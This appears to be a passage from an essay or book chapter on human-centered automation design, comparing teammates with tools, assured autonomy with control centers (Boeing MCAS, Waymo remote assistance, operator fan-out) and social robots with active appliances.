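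Some of the six requirements are harder for a robot to meet than others. Engineers can give a robot a defined role and a model of the task, and they can improve both. A robot has no needs of its own, so either it trivially meets the requirement to set them aside, or that requirement was written for people. Trust between members seems the hardest to meet, because the robot would have to hold an attitude toward its partners. The claim about expectations depends less on the state of the technology, but it is a prediction about behavior, and only experiments that vary the label can test it.

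Teaming researchers reply that critics of the word "teammate" confuse "teammates of humans", meaning machines that cooperate with people on interdependent problems, with "human teammates", meaning machines as capable as people. McCarthy finds this confusion in Shneiderman's complaint that the word encourages designers to emulate human abilities, and in an essay by Sarkar, who asked whether an AI collaborator behaves like a human one in all important respects. The distinction is a good reply to Sarkar, whose test is a definition that teaming researchers can reject. It is a weaker reply to Shneiderman, because the word might lead designers to copy human abilities even if researchers mean something else by it.

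Teams of people and animals support the reply. Dogs hunt, detect bombs and search for survivors alongside people without having to talk or understand the whole mission. In an online discussion among human-factors specialists that McCarthy (2023) opened in *Tools or Teammates?*, Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University suggested thinking of machine teammates as members of another species. She added that the term "teammate" implies neither that the machine is human-like nor that it is in control. The comparison works well for dividing up tasks by ability. It is less useful for design, because a handler learns to read a dog over years of contact, whereas engineers have to build whatever makes a robot readable.

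Mica Endsley, who led a 2021 study of human-AI teaming for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explained in the same discussion why her committee had kept the word "team". She said that the arrangement met the definition of a team, that the concept drew attention to adaptability and to members backing one another up, and that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable. She granted that very little existing AI acted like a teammate. The National Academies definition is demanding because it includes interdependent roles, mutual trust and some operational independence.

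The most developed alternative is coactive design, a method that starts from how people and machines depend on each other. According to a summary on CPS-VO, an online archive for research on computer-controlled physical systems, it was motivated by the desire for robots that are more like interdependent teammates than teleoperated tools or independent automatons. Johnson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "autonomy". A self-sufficient machine can do its task without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. A self-directed machine is free from outside control. A designer can increase either without increasing the other, and neither makes a machine good at working with people.

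They demonstrated the method on an arrangement close to level 6 of the old scale, in which the computer finds options, selects one, tells the person in time to stop it, acts, and reports afterwards if asked. For each step, the designer lists what the person and the computer need from each other. At the selection step, for instance, the person needs a list of options, a ranking and the factors behind it, while the computer needs the person's preferences and constraints. The designer can then see what would happen if the computer went straight from finding options to selecting one. The machine would be more autonomous by the usual measure, but the person would no longer see the options or ask for the selection, so the system would be less transparent and harder to direct.

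Some of these dependencies are optional. A robot may be able to finish its job without reporting progress or warning of a hazard, much as a colleague can finish without calling to say "I'm running late". Johnson and colleagues call this soft interdependence, and they have observed that it separates great teams from good ones. They base this claim on their experience and on research into human teams, and their article includes no measurements of teams with robots. Some experimental evidence supports the related point that independence is not enough. In one of the studies that Bradshaw and colleagues introduced, students played a version of the Blocks World game with software partners. More autonomous partners did not always improve the result, and sometimes made the work more opaque and coordination failures more frequent.

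### How much of the dispute is verbal

Shneiderman and the researchers who favor human-machine teamwork agree on much. Shneiderman wants systems that are comprehensible, predictable and controllable. Bradshaw and colleagues name nearly the same three properties, observability, predictability and directability, among those on which teamwork depends. A National Academies report that builds on Klein and colleagues similarly lists mutual predictability, common ground and the ability to redirect one another. If two engineers designed the same drone, one from Shneiderman's list and the other from Bradshaw's, they would probably give it similar displays and the same stop button. Both sides also reject the ten-level scale as a guide to design. Shneiderman replaced it with two axes, and Johnson and colleagues with a table of dependencies.

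Results that favor cooperation are also compatible with both vocabularies. McCarthy describes a 2019 study by Duros and colleagues in which people and software tried to identify chemical compounds with certain properties. The chemists alone were right about 66% of the time and the software alone about 72%. When the chemists' intuition guided the software's data gathering, accuracy rose to about 76%. One could call this a team, or say that the chemists did better with a powerful instrument once they steered it. McCarthy adds that there are few measurable examples of such gains.

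Some researchers want to abandon both words. In McCarthy's discussion, Michael Rayo of Ohio State University thought "tool" was dangerous because it hides how software affects its user's thinking. Unlike a hammer, a program that processes data and presents a conclusion can change what a person notices. Rayo prefers to speak of joint activity and to design the whole arrangement of people and machines. His objection is a good one against simpler uses of "tool", but Shneiderman's supertools include software that ranks and filters, and Shneiderman's principles already require users to see what it has done.

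*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, takes the opposite view of the dispute, calling the decision between teammate and supertool "a fundamental architectural choice." It traces that choice to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider proposed a symbiosis of people and computers, while Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to augment the human intellect within a system that people control. This history explains why each side reads so much into the other's terms. But the claim about architecture is too strong, because the two designs share many requirements.

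Teaming researchers and Shneiderman still disagree about the rows of the table where a tele-bot needs nothing. A teammate tracks its partner's condition and may act on its own judgment of it. If a pilot stops responding, a human copilot takes over without waiting for permission, and Endsley wanted the word "team" to keep this mutual backup in view. A drone that flies home when it loses its radio link does something similar but can still be a tele-bot, because its operator knew the rule beforehand. Teaming researchers would also let the machine infer that the pilot is confused or overloaded and change the division of work, while Shneiderman's approach would leave that change to the pilot. Agreeing on a name would not settle this disagreement, which is about what a machine may do. The matter was still open in 2025, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a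 set of essays, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?*

### Drones, the da Vinci robot and the Mars rovers

Remotely piloted aircraft show how the better term can change as a technology matures. Johnson and colleagues describe how engineers first worked to make the aircraft self-sufficient at tasks such as stable flight, then had to decide what to let it do without direction, and then had to get several aircraft to work together with their operators. "Tele-bot" fits one pilot flying one aircraft very well, but it fits less well when one person is responsible for ten. Nobody can follow ten video feeds at once, so the aircraft must decide which events deserve the person's attention. The operator's display alone cannot meet this need, which is Klein's ninth challenge.

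In 2012 Bradshaw and colleagues noted that people had played important roles in virtually every significant use of autonomous systems up to then, including military drones and NASA's rovers. They denied that people were needed only until the machines improved, since joint work with people was, or should have been, part of planning and carrying out the mission. They also criticized military briefings that treated the operator's input as a problem to remove. Shneiderman could endorse this argument, although Bradshaw and colleagues made it in support of teamwork between people and machines.

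Shneiderman's clearest example of a tele-bot is the da Vinci surgical system. The surgeon sits at a console and guides instruments that make precise movements in small body cavities. He approvingly quotes its manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, as saying that "Robots don't perform surgery". The company has a commercial and legal interest in saying so, but the description of the console supports the claim. The system meets the demands for predictability and direction almost completely, because the instruments move as the surgeon moves them. It has no goals to negotiate and no need to model the surgeon's intentions. Critics of the tool view, whom McCarthy reports without naming, therefore consider it too easy a test. They argue that surgical robots, cameras and navigation devices do not represent the complex, parallel work for which researchers proposed the teammate metaphor.

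The test is harder to apply when one surgical step is automated. Suppose that the surgeon marks a wound on the screen, starts a stitching program and watches with a hand on the control that stops it. The machine still acts under an operator, with one more automated function, so it remains a tele-bot by definition, although Intuitive's sentence about instruments that the surgeon guides would no longer describe the stitching. Taking over from the program would be the difficult part. If the program silently tightened its grip as the tissue began to tear, it would repeat the problem of the icy wing, and the surgeon would learn of the trouble only when the program could no longer compensate. A good tele-bot would therefore need to show that it was approaching its limits, a requirement from the list for teammates. It would not need to negotiate about whether to operate. A system that carried out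 the whole operation after a single command, with nobody able to intervene, would no longer be a tele-bot in any useful sense.

The Mars rovers are a harder case because of the signal delay. At Mars's average distance of about 140 million miles, a radio signal takes some 12 minutes each way, so no driver on Earth could steer around a rock by watching a video feed. According to Shneiderman, dozens of operators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory control the rovers' various systems, while the rovers use their own sensors to detect obstacles and precipices and plan how to avoid them. Johnson and colleagues describe the Mars rover as tightly controlled by NASA engineers. The rover thus has considerable self-sufficiency over short distances but little self-direction. Because feedback is delayed and many operators divide the work, "supervisory control" describes this arrangement more exactly than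 "tele-bot", which suggests one person steering directly.

Distance alone does not determine how much freedom a spacecraft should have. NASA also developed the Remote Agent Architecture, which Bradshaw and colleagues describe as software meant to direct unmanned spacecraft with people out of the loop, so that a craft could respond to urgent problems or unexpected scientific opportunities before a message could reach Earth and return. A craft run by such software for long periods would have no operator in the ordinary sense, though it would still have a distant owner.

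Planning a rover's drive falls between obstacle avoidance and this kind of independence. An AI model that proposes the route does work that engineers would otherwise do before sending commands, and the delay no longer matters because the planning can happen on Earth. The term "tele-bot" still fits if the engineers compare the route with the terrain, can change any part of it and decide whether to transmit it. They would then be in a similar position to a programmer who approves an agent's code, with the same risk that they keep approving routes but check them less carefully. If they transmitted the routes without checking them, the model would be choosing where the rover went, even though the rover still officially had human operators.

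## Assured autonomy and control centers

To prevent a rover from making a bad drive, assured autonomy relies mainly on evidence, gathered before launch, that the rover's software will detect a precipice and stop. A control center relies mainly on engineers who check the route before transmitting it. The choice between these approaches matters most for machines whose mistakes can kill, such as aircraft and cars.

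### Evidence as the ground for trust

In 2017 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency announced a program named Assured Autonomy, which aimed to show that vehicles with machine-learning components are safe, both during design and in operation. The Computing Community Consortium, which helps American computer scientists set research priorities, held three workshops under the same name in 2019 and 2020. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) reported the results in *Assured Autonomy*. They describe autonomy as a capability that lets systems behave without direct control by a human operator, and assured autonomy as understanding and reducing the risks of operating such systems in society.

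The work begins with a specification, a set of requirements precise enough to check. Topcu and colleagues call the lack of such requirements a significant bottleneck. Requirements for a driverless car have to be more precise than traffic law, which can rely on the judgment of human drivers, even 16-year-olds.

Engineers then verify the design against the requirements. They may be able to prove mathematically that the module controlling the vehicle's movements always meets them, but the evidence for a neural network that recognizes pedestrians has to be statistical. Topcu and colleagues therefore recommend designs that limit the influence of such components and rigorously check their outputs. They also recommend run-time enforcement, in which software monitors the system as it operates and intervenes before it breaks a requirement.

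Suppose a driverless shuttle must always be able to stop two meters short of a pedestrian. It travels at 15 miles per hour, takes half a second to react, and brakes at 4 meters per second squared on dry pavement. It covers about 3.4 meters while reacting and 5.6 while braking, so with the two-meter margin its sensors must detect pedestrians 11 meters ahead. If fog cuts their range to 8 meters, a monitor can calculate that the highest safe speed is just under 12 miles per hour and hold the shuttle to it. On a wet road where the brakes work half as well, the shuttle would need more than 11 meters even at that lower speed, so a monitor that still used the dry-pavement braking rate would allow a collision.

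The engineers could add a sensor for wet roads or keep the shuttle in its garage when it rains. Keeping it in the garage narrows its operating domain, the set of places, speeds and weather for which the engineers have evidence. Topcu and colleagues stress that an assurance argument is useful only in the context its makers assumed. Because learning systems and their surroundings both change, Topcu and colleagues want engineers to treat verification as provisional and keep re-checking their assumptions and revising the design.

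Statistical evidence about rare events accumulates slowly. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers in the United States, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. No company can collect that much evidence before release. Topcu and colleagues describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because a system needs assurance before wide deployment, but complete assurance needs wide deployment.

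"Assurance" has a second meaning in this research. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses "assurances" for the means by which users learn how far to trust an autonomous system. A screen explaining why the shuttle had slowed down might be an assurance in this sense, but an engineer's proof about the braking software would not be one by itself, because passengers could not use it to judge when to trust the shuttle.

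### Sheridan's supervisor and the control center

The control center comes from supervisory control, which Sheridan developed with William Ferrell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. They were studying how people on Earth might handle objects on the Moon by remote control, with a signal delay of a few seconds. Ferrell found that operators moved the remote arm a little, waited to see the result, and then moved it again. If a computer near the arm ran its own fast control loop, the operator could instead command a whole movement and watch the outcome.

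Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring its execution, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. A control center is equipped for these jobs. According to The Next Web, Shneiderman's version has panels dense with information, extensive feedback on each action, a clear picture of what is happening and what will happen next, and an audit trail for investigators. The abstract of his fifteenth chapter, *Assured Autonomy and Control Centers* (2022), mentions centers at NASA and in industry, utilities, the military and air traffic control. Some of them use AI extensively, but their operators know what the machines will do next.

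Shneiderman's control centers need not steer individual machines. In his February 2020 draft, he imagined regional centers for road traffic, like those for air traffic, that would manage the flow of thousands of cars, track frequent near misses and change road speeds in bad weather.

### The dispute over a title

The second Assured Autonomy workshop met in a Phoenix hotel on 20 and 21 February 2020. Shneiderman went there to persuade the organizers to put human control in the name instead of autonomy, and told them that even their title was wrong, according to a New York Times profile by John Markoff that the NZ Herald reprinted. "I've come to see that names and metaphors are very important," he told Markoff. He argued that designers should aim for reliable, safe and trustworthy machines, and that every robot should have the equivalent of a flight data recorder. Shneiderman said that the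 article presented his position well, according to the Institute for Systems Research's *Shneiderman's human-computer interaction advocacy profiled in The New York Times*.

The program in CRA's *Assured Autonomy Workshop #2* (2020) lists an organizing committee drawn entirely from universities and a university laboratory, although Markoff called the event an industry conference. Two of the committee's six members, Nancy Cooke and Missy Cummings, study how people work with machines. Cooke defended the word "teammate" in McCarthy's discussion, and Cummings directed Duke University's Humans and Autonomy Laboratory at the time. The program also included panels on human interactions and on ethics. Shneiderman was therefore addressing people who were already considering the role of human operators.

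The organizers kept the title, but Topcu and colleagues wrote that the goal of assured autonomy was to "amplify, augment, enhance, and empower humans". The same four verbs appear in the draft that Shneiderman dated ten days before the workshop, so he probably influenced the statement of purpose. He was still correcting the word "autonomy" in 2021. He began *Designing for Increased Autonomy & Human Control*, a talk to vehicle safety specialists, by showing the title slide and then the same slide with "Autonomy" changed to "Automation".

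Shneiderman's objection is strongest against the suggestion that a machine will work alone. Topcu and colleagues partly agree with it, since they expect autonomous systems to depend on people and other machines, and operators to need licenses in some form even when the autonomy is assured. His objection to the word "assured" is weaker. According to the HFES reviewer, he wants the goal of design to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable systems rather than assurance of autonomous capabilities. But a shuttle could have all three properties and still crash because its brakes are bad.

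### Two different questions

Assurance concerns how likely a system is to do harm under stated conditions and how people can know this, while a control center concerns who will notice when something goes wrong and what they can do about it. The table lists the work each requires.

| Stage | Assured autonomy | Control center |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Precise requirements, a bounded operating domain, proofs and tests | Trained staff, procedures and rehearsed takeovers |
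| During operation | Monitors that detect a broken assumption and force a safe state | Displays of present and next states, alerts and overrides |
| After a failure | New assumptions, and new tests of the revised design | An audit trail showing what the machine and the operators did |
| Typical weakness | A situation that nobody specified | Operators who notice too late, or who are too few |

One system may need features from both sides of Shneiderman's contrasts. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 sets rules on feedback to weapon operators and also requires designers to reduce the probability of failures, as Shneiderman's slides for the National Academies show. Neither requirement replaces the other. Feedback, for example, is of little use to an operator whose weapon has already fired at the wrong target.

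The Boeing 737 MAX lacked adequate safeguards of both kinds. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software relied on a single sensor to detect when the plane was pitched too steeply against the oncoming air, and then pushed the nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two airliners crashed. The crashes killed 346 people, as Shneiderman (2022) noted in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*.

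According to Shneiderman, the designers believed MCAS could not fail, so they left it out of the user manual and did not train pilots to switch to manual override. In 2019, however, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognize and correct an unintended activation, but had not tested how they would respond when a faulty sensor set off several alerts at once. Boeing had therefore foreseen a failure and relied on pilots to handle it, even though the manual did not describe the system. Under a workable control arrangement, pilots would have known about MCAS and been able to see when it was active. Proper assurance would have ruled out reliance on a single sensor and tested the assumption about pilots.

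### Bainbridge's ironies and Endsley's finding

MCAS was hidden from the people who had to correct it, but even a control center that shows its staff everything faces a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, yet they leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, including watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

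People are poor at watching a display for long when little happens on it. In Norman Mackworth's wartime experiments, observers watched a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. In his 2022 article, Shneiderman warned that fatigue, distraction and complacency reduce vigilance, and proposed using AI to engage and alert operators and to give them feedback on their performance. Alerts cannot help, however, when the software classifies a failure as normal operation.

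Taking over is also hard because operators may lack preparation and practice. Bainbridge reported that operators of industrial processes might come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to see how the plant was behaving. An operator called in by an alarm has no such preparation. Skills also decay without use. The people who supervised the first automated plants had learned by running earlier plants by hand, but their successors would not have had that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

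Endsley measured part of this effect. She defines situation awareness as perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. In 1995 she and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with an expert system that automated the decisions to varying degrees, then made the system fail. After the failure, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide by themselves. They had perceived the relevant facts but understood them less well. These effects were smaller under intermediate automation, which left people some part in the decisions.

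This finding is evidence against a control center whose staff only watch, but it supports one whose staff regularly make decisions. It also weighs against treating a safety driver or a remote supervisor as sufficient proof that an autonomous system is safe. Endsley later generalized it into what she called the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know when they have to take over. Shneiderman's usual target, high automation with high human control, is therefore hardest on operators when the automation is most reliable.

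### How many machines one person can manage

Operators can also fail because they have too many machines to look after. In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed measuring "fan-out", the number of robots one person can manage at once. It depends on neglect time (how long a robot performs acceptably without attention) and interaction time (how long the person then needs to spend on it).

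Suppose a delivery robot runs for 10 minutes unattended and then needs 2 minutes of an operator's time. Each robot goes through a 12-minute cycle and occupies the operator for 2 minutes of it, so the operator can fit six robots into the cycle:

fan-out = (10 + 2) / 2 = 6

Either halving the interaction time to 1 minute or doubling the neglect time to 20 minutes raises fan-out to 11. A designer can therefore get the same calculated gain by improving either the operator's display or the robot's independence.

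Six is an upper limit because the formula assumes that the robots need help in perfect rotation and that the operator understands each situation immediately. Cummings and P. J. Mitchell added waiting times to the calculation. If the operator needs 1 minute to understand each robot's situation before giving 2 minutes of useful help, each robot takes 3 minutes, and fan-out falls to (10 + 3) / 3, or about 4.3.

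Robots also wait while the operator is busy with others. If running times and helping times vary at random (exponentially, in the usual textbook model) around averages of 10 and 2 minutes, each of six robots waits almost 3 minutes on average for the operator. With four robots, the average wait is about 1.3 minutes, but the operator is idle about 40% of the time. Short waits therefore require spare staff, whose attention can drift during long quiet periods.

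Limited fan-out also makes it hard for one engineer to follow dozens of coding agents, but an idle agent does little harm and a software mistake can usually be fixed later. A drone drains its battery while it waits, and a stopped car may block a junction.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a driver, are the largest public test of these ideas. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, employs remote assistance agents whom its cars can contact when the software cannot resolve a situation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The fleet drove over 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

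These figures come to about 43 vehicles per agent. With 70 agents on duty around the clock, they also imply about 34 rides and 340 miles per hour of an agent's work. Some cars are always parked or charging, so the ratio is not a measured fan-out, and it does not show how often the moving cars need help. It does show how independent the cars must be. If every car were on the road and each request took an agent one minute, each car would have to go 42 minutes between requests, and the agents would have no spare time.

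Waymo limits what its remote assistance workers can do. The company told Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, that it had not used remote driving to perform driving tasks, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some staff in the United States could prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 miles per hour to leave a traffic lane, but they had not done so outside training. The cars can reject suggestions from remote staff, according to Interaksyon's copy of the story, published under the same title (2026). The workers give advice only when a car requests it and do not passively monitor live video, according to a summary by the aggregator Particle, *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*.

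Waymo's arrangement hardly meets Shneiderman's definition of a control center, because the staff do not watch the fleet continuously and ordinarily cannot override a car. It is closer to assured autonomy with a help desk, so most of the safety argument has to rest on evidence about the software. But that evidence comes from cars that had staff available to help, so it is stronger support for the safety of the software and staff together than for the safety of the software alone.

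The arrangement avoids some of Bainbridge's ironies. Agents don't have to watch a video feed for hours waiting for a rare failure, because the request directs their attention. If the car can stop and wait, the agent has some time to understand the scene. Agents also practice giving advice all day. They don't practice driving, though Waymo requires them to have driver's licenses.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the car's software must detect when it needs help. If it misclassifies a situation with high confidence, it sends no request and no agent sees the problem. Agents can also give bad advice, and Topcu and colleagues warned that coordination between a system and its operator can introduce new sources of failure. A news report carried by Techyes (2026) describes several safety incidents that involved remote staff. In one of them, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, drove past a school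 bus.

Requests for remote help can also arrive all at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm the decision. Waymo confirmed a few days later that a spike in these requests had created a backlog and that the delayed replies had added to congestion. By its account, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut.

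The average ratio of cars to agents is a poor guide to such a day. Suppose that 300 cars each send a one-minute request at the same moment and 30 agents are free. The last cars will wait nine minutes, even if nobody waits on an ordinary day. Waymo responded partly by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In terms of the fan-out formula, this lengthened the neglect time. It is the cheaper remedy for a large fleet, but it relies more on assurance that the cars will judge such junctions correctly.

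Public oversight of these operations is recent. At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of the remote assistants were in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The day before, Senator Markey had sent 14 questions to seven companies, including Tesla, Aurora and Zoox, asking among other things how often people intervened and how long the signals took. On 31 March his office published the resulting report, *Remote Backseat Operators* (2026), and criticized a patchwork of safety practices and a lack of transparency.

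Senator Markey's office argues that a fully driverless vehicle needs far more rigorous safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup behind the wheel. A driverless car has nobody on board to correct a remote helper's mistake, so greater automation requires stricter standards for the people who assist it.

### Actions too fast for an operator

A remote agent cannot react in time when a child runs into the road. According to Particle, Waymo reported a typical one-way signal delay of about 150 milliseconds from its American centers and 250 from abroad. At 250 milliseconds each way, a car traveling at 30 miles per hour moves almost 7 meters while the image reaches the agent and the response returns, not counting the time the agent needs to think. The onboard system therefore has to make the decision to brake, and only evidence gathered beforehand can justify relying on it.

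Cummings raised this kind of case against Shneiderman in Markoff's New York Times article. Reactors are highly automated, she said, because people often cannot react fast enough to push in the control rods if the reactor goes critical. She thought the degree of collaboration should depend on how uncertain the system is and how critical the outcomes are. Shneiderman had already exempted control rods and airbags from his general recommendation, so the example does not refute him. Her criterion is still more helpful than a list of exceptions, particularly if a designer also considers the time available. The right action for an overheating reactor is known and must be taken within moments. When the lights fail across a city, the right action is less clear, but a car that has pulled over can wait for a person to decide.

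Shneiderman's answer is to separate the time frames of control. His 2022 article describes four in aviation. Automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, and pilots fly the plane minute by minute. Ground controllers and airline managers decide on flight plan changes hour by hour, and managers use recorded engine data to schedule maintenance week by week. On this account, people control the engines over weeks, through the settings and repairs they choose.

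The slower forms of control depend on good records. Early airbags saved many lives but also killed children in low-speed crashes. Engineers and regulators learned of this pattern from the accidents and changed how airbags deploy. In financial markets, high-frequency trading programs have caused "flash crashes" that cost billions of dollars within minutes, but Shneiderman points out that market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage afterwards. They can cancel trades because money can be returned, whereas logs from a pacemaker or a defensive weapon can only help make the next failure less likely.

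## Social robots and active appliances

Shneiderman's fourth contrast is between social robots and active appliances. His lecture slides also list the pacemaker as an active appliance, along with a thermostat, a rice cooker, a coffee maker, a dishwasher, a clothes washer and dryer, and the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner. None of them has a face or converses. Mortezapour and Vitiello (2025), in *Human-centered AI with focus on Human-robot interaction*, trace the term "social robot" to a 1978 issue of the magazine Interface Age. They count Kismet, a robot head that a doctoral student at MIT built in the 1990s, among the earliest examples. It had eyes, eyebrows, lips and a neck, and responded to people in its field of view.

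### Form, behavior and attachment

The phrase "social robot" combines human-like form, social behavior and emotional attachment, which do not always occur together. Human-like form refers to a machine's body and face. Social behavior means following the conventions people use with one another, such as greeting, taking turns in conversation or looking at whoever is speaking. Emotional attachment is a feeling a person has, which designers can encourage but cannot build into the machine.

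| Machine | Human-like or animal-like form | Social behavior | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-test dummy | Yes | None | Not intended |
| Humanoid robot on an assembly line | Yes | Little or none | Not intended |
| Smart speaker with a voice assistant | No | Speech, a name, jokes | In some users |
| Roomba | No | Almost none | In some owners |
| PARO, a robotic baby seal for people with dementia | Yes | Moves and makes sounds when touched | Intended |

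In *"My Roomba Is Rambo"* (2007), Ja-Young Sung and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology found that some owners gave their Roomba vacuum a name and a gender, and even dressed it up. The Roomba had no face, but moving around the house on its own was apparently enough for owners to become attached to it. Designers therefore cannot be sure of preventing attachment by leaving out every human feature.

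Objections to social robots usually apply to only one of three things: the robots' form, their behavior, or people's attachment to them and beliefs about them. Shneiderman criticizes form when he says that wheeled or treaded vehicles make better rescue robots than human-like ones. He criticizes behavior in his example of a rescue team whose software described the robot's video in text messages to the operators. The messages imitated a human scout's reports, but a picture would have given the operators more information sooner. The warnings that Shneiderman takes from Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan mostly concern attachment and belief. Robert expects people to misuse human-like robots they have grown fond of, hold them responsible for things, and misjudge their purpose.

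### What each term commits a designer to

People expect a machine that speaks and looks at them to understand what they say, so its designer has to meet that expectation or lower it. Takanori Shibata, the Japanese engineer who created PARO, chose to lower it. He modeled the robot on a baby harp seal partly because few people have handled one, whereas cat owners would notice if a robot cat behaved unlike a real one.

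Care is harder for a robot to provide than understanding. If a lonely man tells a companion robot that he has stopped taking his heart medicine, the designer must have decided beforehand whether the robot will change the subject, urge him to call a doctor or notify his daughter. Each choice has a drawback. Notifying the daughter, for example, betrays a confidence that the robot's manner invited. People seldom confide in appliances, so appliance designers rarely face this question.

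Attachment to a social robot also creates obligations for its manufacturer that continue after the sale. Owners of a discontinued coffee maker will probably complain about spare parts, but they are unlikely to grieve. Sony stopped making its robot dog Aibo in 2006 and stopped repairing the original models in 2014, after which a Buddhist temple in Japan held funerals for dogs that no longer worked.

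An active appliance needs a task with a clear end that its sensors can detect. An ordinary rice cooker detects the end of cooking with a heat sensor under the pot, so its designer had to model the boiling of water but not the cook. While free water remains in the pot, the temperature stays near 100 degrees Celsius. When the rice has absorbed the water, the temperature rises, and the cooker turns off or switches to keeping the rice warm.

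The user must also understand the settings. A washing machine offers a few programs and temperatures, and shows how long the wash will take. Some of Shneiderman's own examples meet this requirement poorly. A patient cannot adjust an implanted pacemaker, so a clinician has to understand and change its settings. The Google Nest thermostat, also on his slides, is designed to learn a household's schedule from how people turn the dial. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Rayoung Yang and Mark Newman interviewed 23 people who lived with a Nest. The users liked it overall but found its learning less useful and less intuitive than they had expected, chiefly because it could not infer why they had changed the temperature. Someone who turns up the heat for a grandmother visiting one Sunday does not want a warmer house every Sunday. The Nest looks like an appliance, but it has the weakness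 of an intelligent agent because it guesses what its user wants.

### Mumford's obstacle of animism

Shneiderman takes his historical case for appliances from Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic of technology. In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), Mumford described an "obstacle of animism" that had held back the development of machines. He argued that as long as people expected a tree or a ship to behave like a living creature, they could hardly isolate the one function they wanted and build a mechanism for it. Henderson, in *Laying the Groundwork for The Machine*, explains the point with Mumford's example of flight, which engineers did not achieve by copying the movement of birds' wings.

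Mumford called the remedy "dissociation". According to *The Role of Dissociation in Technology Innovation* (2018), a blog essay on the book, he meant looking at a thing apart from its cultural associations to see its mechanical possibilities. He thought that realistic imitations of people and animals were the least effective machines. His example was Jacques de Vaucanson, an 18th-century French inventor who built a mechanical duck that appeared to eat and digest food. Mumford noted that engineers remember Vaucanson for his loom.

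The washing machine, the most familiar of Shneiderman's examples, shows how dissociation works. A machine that imitated a person doing laundry would need hands to grip wet cloth, arms to rub it against a washboard, and eyes to find the stains. But rubbing serves to move the cloth against water and soap, which a turning drum can do. The drum then spins faster to remove the water, replacing wringing by hand. The resulting machine looks nothing like a person and washes several kilograms at once.

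The argument has limits. Mumford was writing about people who believed that objects had spirits, whereas an engineer building a humanoid robot may just want a machine that can climb existing stairs. Copying nature can also result from analysis, since aircraft have wings because their designers separated lift from flapping. The argument is weakest when the function is social. A pet's purpose is the owner's response to it, so a designer cannot extract a mechanical purpose and discard the rest of the animal. Dissociation can still help, but designers have to apply it to the pet's features, by asking whether its warmth, fur, movement or voice produces the comfort.

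### Nass's fallacy

Clifford Nass's experiments gave social design its scientific support. In one of the best known, people were tutored by a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer were kinder than those who used another computer or paper, as though they wanted to avoid offending it. The participants were experienced computer users, and they denied that anyone would be polite to a machine.

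Nass and his colleagues found similar reactions to flattery, to the gender of a computer's voice and to membership of a team. Shneiderman accepts these results, but he uses the term "Nass's fallacy" for the inference that designers should make machines social because people respond to them socially. To justify that inference, a designer would need to know that the social response helps with the task and that no other design would help more. Shneiderman's complaint is that Nass's team did not compare their social machines with well-designed alternatives.

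Nass later rejected the idea of robot teammates, but his findings have a practical use that the charge of fallacy can obscure. If people react socially to machines whether or not designers intend it, then even appliance makers must consider tone. An error message that seems to blame the user will annoy people, even if nobody intended the blame. The findings therefore support avoiding social mistakes in every product, which is a much weaker conclusion than that products should have personalities.

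Shneiderman believes the stronger conclusion still influences the field. He reports that most researchers regard social robots as inevitable, and he calls the familiar image of a human hand shaking a robot's "archaic and misguided". Mortezapour and Vitiello take the view he opposes. In their account, robots have changed from tools to collaborators because they can now analyze emotions, learn over long periods and ask for feedback. They also consider the sense of being understood by a machine a new human experience that may reduce stress. These arguments are about what robots can do. To answer Shneiderman, Mortezapour and Vitiello would need evidence that people fare better with such robots than with something simpler.

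### The commercial record since 2020

In 2020 Shneiderman supported his advice with a list of products. Most of the social robots on it had failed, and the Roomba was his example of a successful appliance. The table gives the latest known outcome for each product.

| Product | What it was | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Postal Buddy | A US Postal Service kiosk of the early 1990s, meant to be cute and likable | Customers rejected it, and the Postal Service canceled it in 1993 |
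| Jibo | A swiveling tabletop robot for the family, at $899 | The company failed in 2018, about a year after the first deliveries |
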